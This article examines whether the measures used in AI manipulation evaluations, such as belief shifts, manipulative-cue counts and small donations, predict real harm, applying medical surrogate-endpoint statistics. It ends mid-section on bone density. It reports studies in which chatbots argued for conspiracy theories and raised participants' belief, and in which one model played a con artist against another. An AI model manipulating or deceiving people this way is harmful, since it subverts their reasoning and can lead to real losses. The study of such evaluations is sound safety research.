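# When intermediate measures in AI manipulation evaluations predict real harm

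## What manipulation evaluations measure and what the measures stand for

Manipulation evaluations test how AI systems influence people, and in particular whether they do it by bypassing people's reasoning. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and academic groups run them to learn what a language model could do in the wrong hands. Some tests count manipulative tactics in a model's replies. Others record whether participants' opinions or choices change after they talk with the model. Hardly any observe harm itself, such as lost savings, a changed vote or an injury. Evaluators treat what they measure as a sign of what would happen outside the study, so a test's usefulness depends on how well its measure predicts harm.

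*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show the gap. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost no safeguards left, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the conspiracy. In a later experiment, three of the four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, and belief fell. One participant, who suspected the government of spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, went from 49% to 99% confidence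 in a single conversation with the standard GPT-4o. By then, the participant's messages had turned to standing up to people in power.

A corrective conversation followed at once, in which the chatbot rebutted the false claims, and the same participant finished at 10%. The experiments therefore can't show whether anyone would have been harmed, or what a person at 99% would have done the following week.

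### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, whether by reasons or by manipulation. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Deception, which causes false beliefs on purpose, is one form of manipulation. These definitions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

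Other researchers define manipulation differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to influence without a person's "full awareness or understanding". The definition affects what a test counts as manipulation. For example, a chatbot that openly tries to make a user feel guilty may impair the user's reasoning without hiding anything, while one that recites true facts for an undisclosed sponsor hides its purpose but may leave the user's reasoning intact.

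Real conversations also mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. If the client then exercises more, we can't tell from the change in behaviour which of the two caused it. A shift in belief after talking with a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people, calls its measure of changed minds and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy.

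Manipulation evaluations distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the model, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics in its replies, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency.

### The chain from output to harm

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is an earlier or easier measurement that takes the place of the target outcome, which is the outcome researchers care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial whose surrogate outcome was blood pressure two months after treatment began, and whose target outcomes were strokes, heart disease and death. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker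 Working Group, 2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, says that a surrogate does not itself measure the benefit of interest, but that scientific evidence must support the expectation that it predicts that benefit, or harm.

Common measures of AI manipulation cover different steps in the chain from a model's reply to a target outcome.

| Link | What evaluators record | What stays unknown |
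|---|---|---|
| Model output | Counts of manipulative cues; rates of false statements | Whether the reply changes anyone's mind |
| Belief or attitude | Agreement scales; shifts in belief from before to after | Whether the person would act on it, and how long it lasts |
| Intention | Stated likelihood of sharing a post; stated willingness to sign or buy | Whether the person follows through |
| Cheap action | Clicks; petition signatures; small donations | Whether the person would do the same with more at stake |
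| Costly action | Seldom anything; examples would be handing over savings or stopping a treatment | Whether the action left anyone worse off |
| Harm to a person or a population | Almost nothing inside an evaluation | How much of the harm the model caused |

Measures at the first link need only transcripts, not human participants. Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker score the accuracy of the chatbot's claims, and in the first experiment 26.5% of its claims supporting the conspiracies were plainly false. This rate does not capture misleading uses of true statements. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and the researchers found that their chatbot did this when told to stick to accurate information.

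Most human studies measure nothing past the second link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven representative experiments, and six of them report a change in what people believed or agreed with. The seventh recorded how many errors people made in a half-hour task while an AI system tried to sabotage their work.

Belief scores can suggest a larger effect than measures one step closer to harm, such as willingness to spread the belief. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had raised belief by 23 and 21 points, but the proportion of participants who said they would publish a post favouring the conspiracy rose by less than nine percentage points with either model, too little to rule out chance.

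The name of a measure doesn't reliably show its place on the chain. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would anonymously sign a petition from a local non-profit, which the researchers had invented. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions. Participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Both studies report petition signing, but the first measure is much closer to intention.

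Donation measures vary even more. Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a bonus to a real organisation, and also let them raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, which takes effort instead of money. Participants in the Google DeepMind study could donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that, unknown to them, did not exist. MakeMePay, an OpenAI test, is one of nine automated methods that *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares. Its outcome is called a donation, but no people take part. One language model plays a con artist, another plays the victim, and the score is the average number of pretend dollars the victim hands over.

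Even the real actions in these studies are small. Hackenburg and colleagues describe theirs as "relatively low-cost" and leave open whether the effects would carry over to an action like vaccination. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), another study that used real-money donations, notes that persuasion contests outside the laboratory depend on consequential actions, such as how people vote.

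Harm in a population depends on exposure as well as on the effect on participants. Exposure is how many people encounter the influence attempt and engage with it outside a study. A paid participant talks to the chatbot because the study requires it, while other people can close the window or never raise the subject.

### How studies express an effect

Four terms recur below. In a randomised comparison, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the treatment. Percentage points are the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 33% is 13 points. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A correlation, written r, runs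 from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together.

Odds ratios, before-and-after changes and correlations can each mislead about harm. An odds ratio of 2 describes a rise from 20% to about 33%, but also a rise from 1% to just under 2%. In a town of 100,000 people, the first is about 13,000 additional cases and the second about 1,000. The 13.6 points in the conspiracy experiment are a change from before to after, not a difference from a group that had no persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because similar participants in earlier studies had barely changed their beliefs. Among people who heard the case for a conspiracy, the change in a person's belief correlated with the change in what that person would share at r = 0.41, which means that only about 17% of the variation in sharing changes was associated with changes in belief.

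### Why evaluators stop short of harm

The most obvious reason evaluations don't measure real harm is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues regard inducing real harm in participants as indefensible and settle for low-level, ostensible harm, such as giving up a bonus. Costello and colleagues used mock posts because they did not want to cause people to publish conspiracy theories. Safeguards also limit what researchers can observe. If they correct a false belief minutes after planting it, they can't see what the belief would have led to. Some evaluators avoid the problem by replacing human participants with simulated ones, but this moves the measurement further from real harm. Dementaviciute and colleagues see the ability to cover high-risk forms of persuasion as an advantage of automated tests.

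Severe harm is also rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a serious potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This rate measures potential rather than actual harm, and the researchers could seldom see what users went on to do. They did find some users who acted on conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted.

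Detecting an effect on rare harms takes very large experiments. Suppose a harm affects one person in a thousand and a manipulative model doubles the rate. By the standard calculation, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, the first conspiracy experiment found its effect on belief with 1,092 people in total.

Harm can also take a long time to appear. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to form, and a bad investment may take years to fail. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) followed 3,160 people through eight weeks of everyday chatbot use, far longer than the usual single conversation, but the final outcome it measured was still an attitude towards a policy.

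Developers want an answer before release, when the model has no users to harm. The model's own behaviour is what they can observe reliably at that stage, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the related problem of how much AI helps people who intend harm, notes that large human studies can take months while models change from week to week. It recommends safe substitute tasks, but warns that performance on them does not always predict what people do in real situations.

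Medical researchers accept surrogates for much the same reasons: they allow shorter, smaller and less expensive trials, and they can avoid ethical or practical obstacles. Manyara and colleagues also note that surrogates leave more uncertainty about a treatment's true effect on the target outcome and provide too little information about its harms. The same uncertainty appears in Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. King (2026) presents the materials as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but also notes that behaviour in the controlled setting does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

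### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

So far, harm has meant a consequence at the end of the chain. Many philosophers hold that manipulation also wrongs a person when it happens, regardless of what follows, because it subverts that person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, the damage that results from what the person comes to believe or do.

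Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Someone may persuade a parent, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. This is outcome harm without process harm, and a count of manipulative cues would be zero. In the opposite case, a chatbot frightens a user into a medical check-up that turns out to be useful.

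A cue count can therefore be read in two ways. As a measure of process harm, it is nearly direct, because the tactic appears in the transcript. It resembles an intermediate endpoint in medicine. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistics of surrogates, gives the example of how often a patient has angina (chest pain from heart disease). Having less angina benefits the patient even if the treatment does not prevent a heart attack. But a transcript records only the attempt to manipulate. It does not show whether the appeal to guilt clouded the reader's judgement or merely annoyed them, so Akbulut and colleagues call their cue counts a proxy even for process harm.

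The same count is a surrogate for outcome harm, with several causal steps between the two. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that they are connected because manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, people choose less well when this happens, and poorer choices more often end badly. The reasoning is plausible, but each step could fail. The tactic may not work, the choice may be trivial, or the user may have been heading for the same decision anyway. Akbulut and colleagues treat the connection as an empirical question, suggesting that cue counts could predict a model's impact after release if studies found a strong association between the two.

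Whether a measure is a surrogate thus depends on the target outcome, which evaluators do not always name. European law ties its ban on manipulative AI to significant harm, so under that standard a shift in belief is only a surrogate. Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered as soon as they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality. On their view, the participant who reached 99% had lost something before taking any action, and the belief scale measured that loss directly.

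## The tests medicine uses to decide whether a substitute outcome can be trusted

An evaluator who has named a target outcome, such as money lost in a bad investment, still has to show that a shift in belief predicts it. A correlation between the two isn't enough. Even if people with more faith in an investment put more money into it, a chatbot that raises their faith won't necessarily make them invest more. Medical researchers have made this mistake with drugs, and statisticians have spent almost four decades working out what else a substitute outcome, or surrogate, must satisfy.

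In these tests, Z is the treatment, here whether a participant talked with the chatbot (Z = 1) or was in the control group (Z = 0). S is the surrogate outcome, such as belief on a scale from 0 to 100. T is the target outcome, such as whether the participant invests.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate by the statistical test it allows. S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write this as:

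f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

Here f(S) is the distribution of S among all participants, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within each group. The double arrow means that the chatbot has no effect on belief (the left side) if and only if it has no effect on investing (the right side).

The definition always refers to a particular treatment. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may be a valid surrogate for one intervention but not for others. Belief might be a good surrogate for investing when a chatbot argues from evidence, but a poor one when the chatbot wears people down.

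Prentice also proposed four criteria that researchers can check against data:

- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the target outcome.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the target outcome.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among people with the same value of S, the treatment makes no further difference to T. Statisticians also write this as T ⊥ Z | S, "T is independent of Z given S".

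The demand for independence does most of the work. Take everyone who ends the study with a belief of 70. If T is independent of Z given S, those who reached 70 after talking with the chatbot are exactly as likely to invest as those who reached it without the chatbot. An identity from probability theory shows why this matters:

f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

The rate of investing in a group is the average of the rates at each level of belief, weighted by how many people hold that level. A chatbot can therefore change the group's rate only by moving people from one level of belief to another or by changing how often people at a given level invest. Independence rules out the second, so if the chatbot doesn't change the distribution of belief, it can't change the rate of investing.

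Few surrogates meet this requirement, because any effect of the treatment on the target outcome that bypasses the surrogate violates it. A chatbot might get people to invest by making them feel rushed, tiring them out, or showing them a payment link, without changing what they think of the investment. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that the requirement rules out both direct effects and effects through unmeasured variables. They consider it more plausible for several relevant measures together than for a single one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

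Even a surrogate that met the demand would be hard to confirm, because researchers would have to prove that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of the drug interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The target outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. The drug was harmful, with 54% of the patients who took it reaching the target outcome, against 38% on placebo. Early loss of vision also strongly predicted the later loss, as patients who had it were at about 19 times the odds of reaching the target outcome.

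The drug's odds ratio for the target outcome was 1.93. After the researchers adjusted for early loss of vision, it fell to 1.44, which was no longer distinguishable from 1. This doesn't prove that the surrogate captures the whole effect, because a trial of 190 people is too small to distinguish a remaining effect of 1.44 from none. With fewer patients, the surrogate would pass even more easily. As Buyse and Molenberghs explain, the criterion can be used to reject a bad surrogate but not to validate a good one.

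Adjusting for S also undoes part of what randomisation achieved. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens describe this as selection bias, which arises because S is itself a result of the treatment. Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's belief by 10 points. A chatbot user who ends at 70 would have been at 60 without it, while a control participant at 70 got there without the chatbot and may well have been keener on investing from the start. Comparing the two mixes the chatbot's influence with differences that existed before the study, so the criterion can appear to fail when it holds, or the reverse.

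### How much of the effect the surrogate accounts for

If nobody can prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect, researchers can try to estimate how much of it the surrogate captures. Three researchers, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, proposed this in 1992. Their measure, the proportion of treatment effect explained, is:

PTE = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the difference in T between the groups. The adjusted effect is the difference among people with the same value of S. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of participants who invest by 10 percentage points, but the difference between the groups is 4 points among people with equal belief. The PTE is then 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, so belief accounts for 60% of the effect. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of the PTE's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, to exceed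 a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

In practice the interval is usually far too wide for that. In the eye trial, the PTE was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. The upper end would mean the surrogate explains 435% of the drug's effect. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

The problem comes from dividing one uncertain number by another, and it is worst when the unadjusted effect is small. An effect of 2 points that falls to 1 after adjustment gives a PTE of 0.5. If chance lowered both figures by 1.5 points, the PTE would be 1 − (−0.5/0.5) = 2. Despite its name, the PTE isn't a true proportion, because it exceeds 1 whenever adjustment reverses the direction of the effect and is negative whenever adjustment makes the effect larger.

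A stable estimate requires a large and precisely measured effect on the target outcome, and researchers who had one would have little need for a surrogate. This is a serious obstacle for manipulation evaluations, because even a trial large enough to detect that a chatbot doubles a rare harm would measure the effect much too imprecisely to use it as a denominator.

Buyse and Molenberghs object to the PTE for another reason, showing that it combines two separate things: how closely S and T are linked in individual people, and the size of the treatment's effect on T relative to its effect on S. They recommend reporting them separately. In the eye trial, the link within individuals was strong and fairly well established, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The ratio of the two treatment effects was 0.94, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the effect on later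 vision could have been anywhere from a fifth of the effect on early vision to about three times as large. This ratio is harder to estimate from a single trial, which contains many patients but only one pair of treatment effects.

### Evidence from many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, took the approach to several trials at once. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, and here each study supplies its own pair of effects. Researchers can then examine two kinds of association:

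- Individual-level association: people who score higher on the surrogate also score higher on the target outcome.
- Trial-level association: interventions with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the target outcome.

To measure trial-level association, researchers estimate the effect on S and the effect on T in every trial. They plot each trial as a point, with its effect on S on the horizontal axis and its effect on T on the vertical axis, and draw the best-fitting straight line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on T that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the line doesn't help predict the effect on T, to 1, where it predicts that effect perfectly.

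A surrogate can predict how patients will fare without predicting how much a treatment will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 trials of drugs given to 11,955 patients before breast cancer surgery. The candidate surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. Patients who achieved it had relapses, deaths and similar events at less than half the rate of those who didn't. Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03, so a drug's effect on the response rate barely predicted how much it would delay those events. By contrast, in eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of breast cancer, survival without a return of the disease predicted overall survival at both levels, with an individual-level correlation of 0.90 and a trial-level R² of 0.85.

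Buyse and colleagues explain why a surrogate can predict individual outcomes well but treatment effects badly. The treatment may act on the target directly, as the pushy chatbot does when it makes people feel rushed. S and T may also share causes. People who trust strangers easily may both form stronger beliefs and spend more, so belief and spending would correlate even if changing someone's belief did not change their spending. Finally, other people may react to the surrogate. Doctors who see that a tumour has not disappeared often prescribe a more aggressive drug after surgery, which can narrow the difference in survival between patients who started on different treatments. An investment study could be affected in the same way if a daughter noticed her father's sudden enthusiasm for a cryptocurrency and took away his bank card.

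Individual-level association is the easier of the two to find, and some manipulation studies already report it. For example, Costello and colleagues found a correlation between changes in belief and changes in sharing. This correlation is across participants, so it doesn't show whether a model that shifts belief twice as far also causes more sharing. The two kinds of association can even have opposite signs.

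Researchers could estimate trial-level association for AI manipulation by treating each comparison between a condition and a control group as a trial, and measuring both belief and the target outcome in every trial. They would need many conditions, because with only two, a fitted line passes through both points and R² equals 1 regardless of how well belief predicts the outcome.

A high R² can also fall as treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until a tumour grew predicted overall survival with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials, when patients had few other treatments. A later analysis of 22 trials, from a period when more active drugs were available after the tumour grew, found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a relationship found with existing drugs may not hold for one that works in a new way. Language models change faster than cancer drugs,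 so a relationship between belief and spending that researchers established with single text conversations might not hold for a model that speaks aloud, remembers the user for months or handles payments.

There is no obvious value of R² at which a surrogate becomes good enough. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) also note in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* that unless R² equals 1, some uncertainty about the effect on the target outcome remains however large the new trial is. The statisticians Burzykowski and Buyse therefore proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of some effect on the target outcome. A band around the fitted line shows how far a new trial's result could plausibly fall from it, and the threshold is the point at which the band no longer includes zero.

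If earlier experiments put the threshold for belief in an investment at 8 points, evaluators could predict that a new model that raises belief by 12 points also raises investing. If the model raised belief by only 5 points, they could not predict its effect on investing either way, so they could not call it safe on that basis. If the threshold were 40 points, belief would be useless in practice, since few chatbots raise it that much.

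### Principal stratification and causal necessity

Meta-analysis can show that effects on the surrogate (S) and the true outcome (T) are correlated, but not why. In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed a test based on causal effects. Each participant has two potential values of the surrogate, which here is belief: S(1) if they talk with the chatbot and S(0) if they don't. A principal stratum is a group of people who share the same two values. One stratum might contain everyone whose belief would be 40 without the chatbot and 60 with it, and another everyone whose belief would be 40 in either case.

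These groupings remove the bias in Prentice's comparison. A person's pair of values doesn't depend on which group they were randomly assigned to, so chatbot users and control participants within a stratum remain comparable. Any difference in investing between them is therefore an effect of the chatbot.

Frangakis and Rubin then imposed a condition called causal necessity: where the treatment has no effect on S, it has no effect on T. Gilbert and Hudgens express it in terms of average risk, and add a second condition, causal sufficiency:

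- Average causal necessity: in every stratum where S(1) = S(0), the risk of T is the same with and without the treatment.
- Average causal sufficiency: there is some amount C such that, in every stratum where S(1) and S(0) differ by more than C, the risk of T differs too.

The motivating example was HIV vaccines. If researchers knew that an antibody level above 1,000 was sufficient for protection, they could predict from a blood sample whom the vaccine would protect. In a manipulation study, a test of necessity would look at people whose opinion of an investment the chatbot can't change. Some of them might hand over money anyway, to be polite or to end the conversation, which would show that a change in belief isn't necessary for the harm.

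No study can sort its participants this way directly, because no participant can be observed both talking with the chatbot and not talking with it. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) shows that the strata generally can't be recovered from data without strong assumptions, which data can't confirm. According to Margueritte and colleagues, even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how effects on S and effects on T are related within individuals.

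In HIV vaccine trials, almost nobody on placebo develops an immune response to HIV. S(0), the response without the vaccine, is therefore the same for nearly everyone, and researchers only need to estimate S(1), the response with it. Similarly, in belief experiments, a participant's score beforehand is a fair guess at their S(0), because people's beliefs barely change in a short study without a persuasive conversation.

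S(1) is still unknown for the control group, who never used the chatbot. Gilbert and Hudgens would predict it from a characteristic measured before the study, assuming that this characteristic does not help predict T once S(1) is known. A personality test for gullibility might predict how much a chatbot would change someone's beliefs. But gullible people probably also spend money more readily at any given level of belief, which would break the assumption.

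*Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 88 papers on validation methods. It concluded that causal methods such as principal stratification may be the most appropriate in theory, but that meta-analytic methods were ahead in practice because researchers can compute and interpret them more easily.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can lower the target outcome even when it raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the target outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate satisfies several of the formal definitions, including the one based on principal stratification.

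In an invented example, a chatbot promotes an investment and raises belief in it by 10 points on average. Each additional point of belief raises the share of people who invest by 0.3 percentage points, so the change in belief adds 3 percentage points. But the chatbot also repeats itself and demands an answer, which puts some people off whatever they think of the investment and lowers the share by 5 percentage points. The total effect is 3 − 5 = −2 percentage points, so if 20% of the control group invest, only 18% of the chatbot users do.

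Belief rose, and people with stronger beliefs were more likely to invest. An evaluator with only this information would report that the chatbot persuades people to make bad investments, when it actually makes them less likely to invest. The PTE doesn't help either. The unadjusted effect is −2 and the adjusted effect is −5, so the PTE is 1 − (5/2) = −1.5, which can't be interpreted as a proportion.

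The error is more dangerous when the signs are reversed. Suppose another chatbot argues so clumsily that it lowers belief by 10 points, which reduces investing by 3 percentage points, but a countdown clock in the conversation increases investing by 5. Investing then rises by 2 percentage points, although the belief scores look reassuring. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) lists this among four versions of the paradox and shows that knowing whether S raises or lowers T does not rule out any of them.

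*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out a treatment raising the surrogate while making the target outcome less likely. The target outcome must become more likely as the surrogate rises, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards and not just its average, and people at the same level of the surrogate must fare no worse on the target outcome with the treatment than without it. The pushy chatbot violates the third condition, since its users invest less than control participants with equal belief. But an evaluator could discover this only with data on investing, which the surrogate was supposed to replace. Data from older models could fill the gap only if the new model had no new ways of pressuring people.

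A surrogate that correctly predicts a treatment's average effect may still miss rare, severe harms. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and the surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment harms some people. A chatbot could leave a thousand people slightly more sceptical of an investment and frighten one of them into wiring his savings. Average belief and average investing would both fall despite the harm to that person.

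### Safety claims and alarms

Prentice's double arrow combines two implications, and evaluators rarely need both at once. A developer who justifies releasing a model on the grounds that it didn't change beliefs assumes that no effect on S implies no effect on T. A researcher who warns that a model is dangerous because it did change beliefs assumes that an effect on S implies an effect on T. Neither implication follows from the other, so a measure can support claims of safety but not warnings of danger, or the reverse.

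Independence of T from Z given S, together with an unchanged distribution of S, is enough for the safety claim, as the identity above showed. It isn't enough for the alarm. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an artificial data set that satisfies the independence condition and still breaks the link from S to T. Their numbers, with a chatbot in place of the medical treatment, look like this:

| Belief after the study | People without the chatbot | People with the chatbot | Share who invest, in either group |
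|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| Middling | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| High | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 56% |

The chatbot polarises its users. The number of firm believers rises from 150 to 250, and belief strongly predicts investing. But the share of people who invest stays at 56%, because the additional sceptics offset the additional believers. A rise in belief can also be a false alarm if the people whose beliefs change have no money to invest.

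Measures early in the causal chain tend to suit safety claims better, if they are broad. If a chatbot did not change what people believed, felt, intended or trusted, it would be hard to see how it could make them act against their interests. But a change on such a broad measure would be very poor evidence of harm, because any useful conversation changes at least one of these things, including one in which a chatbot talks a user out of a scam.

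By contrast, measures near the end of the chain are more convincing when they find a problem than when they find none. If participants give a stranger their real bank details because a chatbot urged them to, few people would dispute that the result is alarming. But even if they refuse, the same chatbot might still persuade them to stop taking a medicine.

Counts of manipulative cues can fail in both directions, since a tactic may not work and a model can mislead people without using one.

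The two claims also require different statistical evidence. An alarm requires an effect on S large enough to clear the surrogate threshold. A safety claim requires evidence that any effect on S is too small to matter, and a statistically non-significant result doesn't provide it. Suppose a study finds a change in belief of 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1 to 3. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with an increase of 3 points. If each point of belief raises investing by 0.3 percentage points, an increase that large would mean 900 additional investors in a population of 100,000. Even that figure assumes that the chatbot influences investing only through belief.

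## Medical trials in which substitute outcomes misled, and some in which they worked

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that between 17% and 78% of medical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how surrogates are defined. If researchers don't also measure the target outcome, a misleading surrogate can go unnoticed. In three drug trials that measured both, the surrogate improved but patients fared worse.

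### Irregular heartbeats

Some people develop irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and they are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress the irregular beats. Over a quarter of a million patients a year received them in the United States alone, according to Fleming and Powers (2012) in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*.

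The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. The researchers first gave them to patients openly to find those who responded. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* describes a response as suppression of 80–90% of the irregular beats. The researchers then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate, so if suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so in this group.

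NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). By these totals, the death rate was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, although Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled it. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

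Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so a safety monitor who looked only at these milder problems would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 and continued with a third drug, moricizine. They ended that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's trial registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

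### Cholesterol

People with high LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart disease, while those with high HDL cholesterol tend to have less. Torcetrapib lowers LDL and raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to take torcetrapib or a placebo. All the patients also took atorvastatin, a standard drug for lowering LDL.

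After a year, patients on torcetrapib had 72% more HDL and 25% less LDL than when they started. But their death rate was 58% higher than the placebo group's (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and their rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was 25% higher (9% to 44%). The trial was due to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that it ended after a median of 550 days.

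The cause is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure, the pressure when the heart contracts, by 5.4 mmHg, which was an obvious possible cause. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients with larger rises in pressure died less often than those with smaller ones. Blood pressure could still have contributed, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to large and small rises. The drug also increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt in the body, and deaths were more common among patients whose blood salts had changed most. The investigators found that pattern only by searching the data afterwards, and they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

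*Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk* (2010) gives a 94% probability that anacetrapib, a second CETP blocker, does not cause the 25% increase in cardiovascular events seen with torcetrapib. This is some evidence that the harm was specific to torcetrapib, but it doesn't show that anacetrapib's large improvement in cholesterol prevents heart attacks.

Before this trial, evidence from several kinds of treatment seemed to support cholesterol as a surrogate. In a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming explained that statins, the drug class that includes atorvastatin, lowered LDL by about 30% and that reductions of this size predicted better survival. Torcetrapib changed cholesterol by a different mechanism, and the earlier evidence did not apply to it.

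### Bone density

Osteoporosis lowers bone density and makes bones easier to break. Sodium fluoride raises bone density, so researchers tested whether it also prevents fractures. They randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures to take 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Both groups took calcium.

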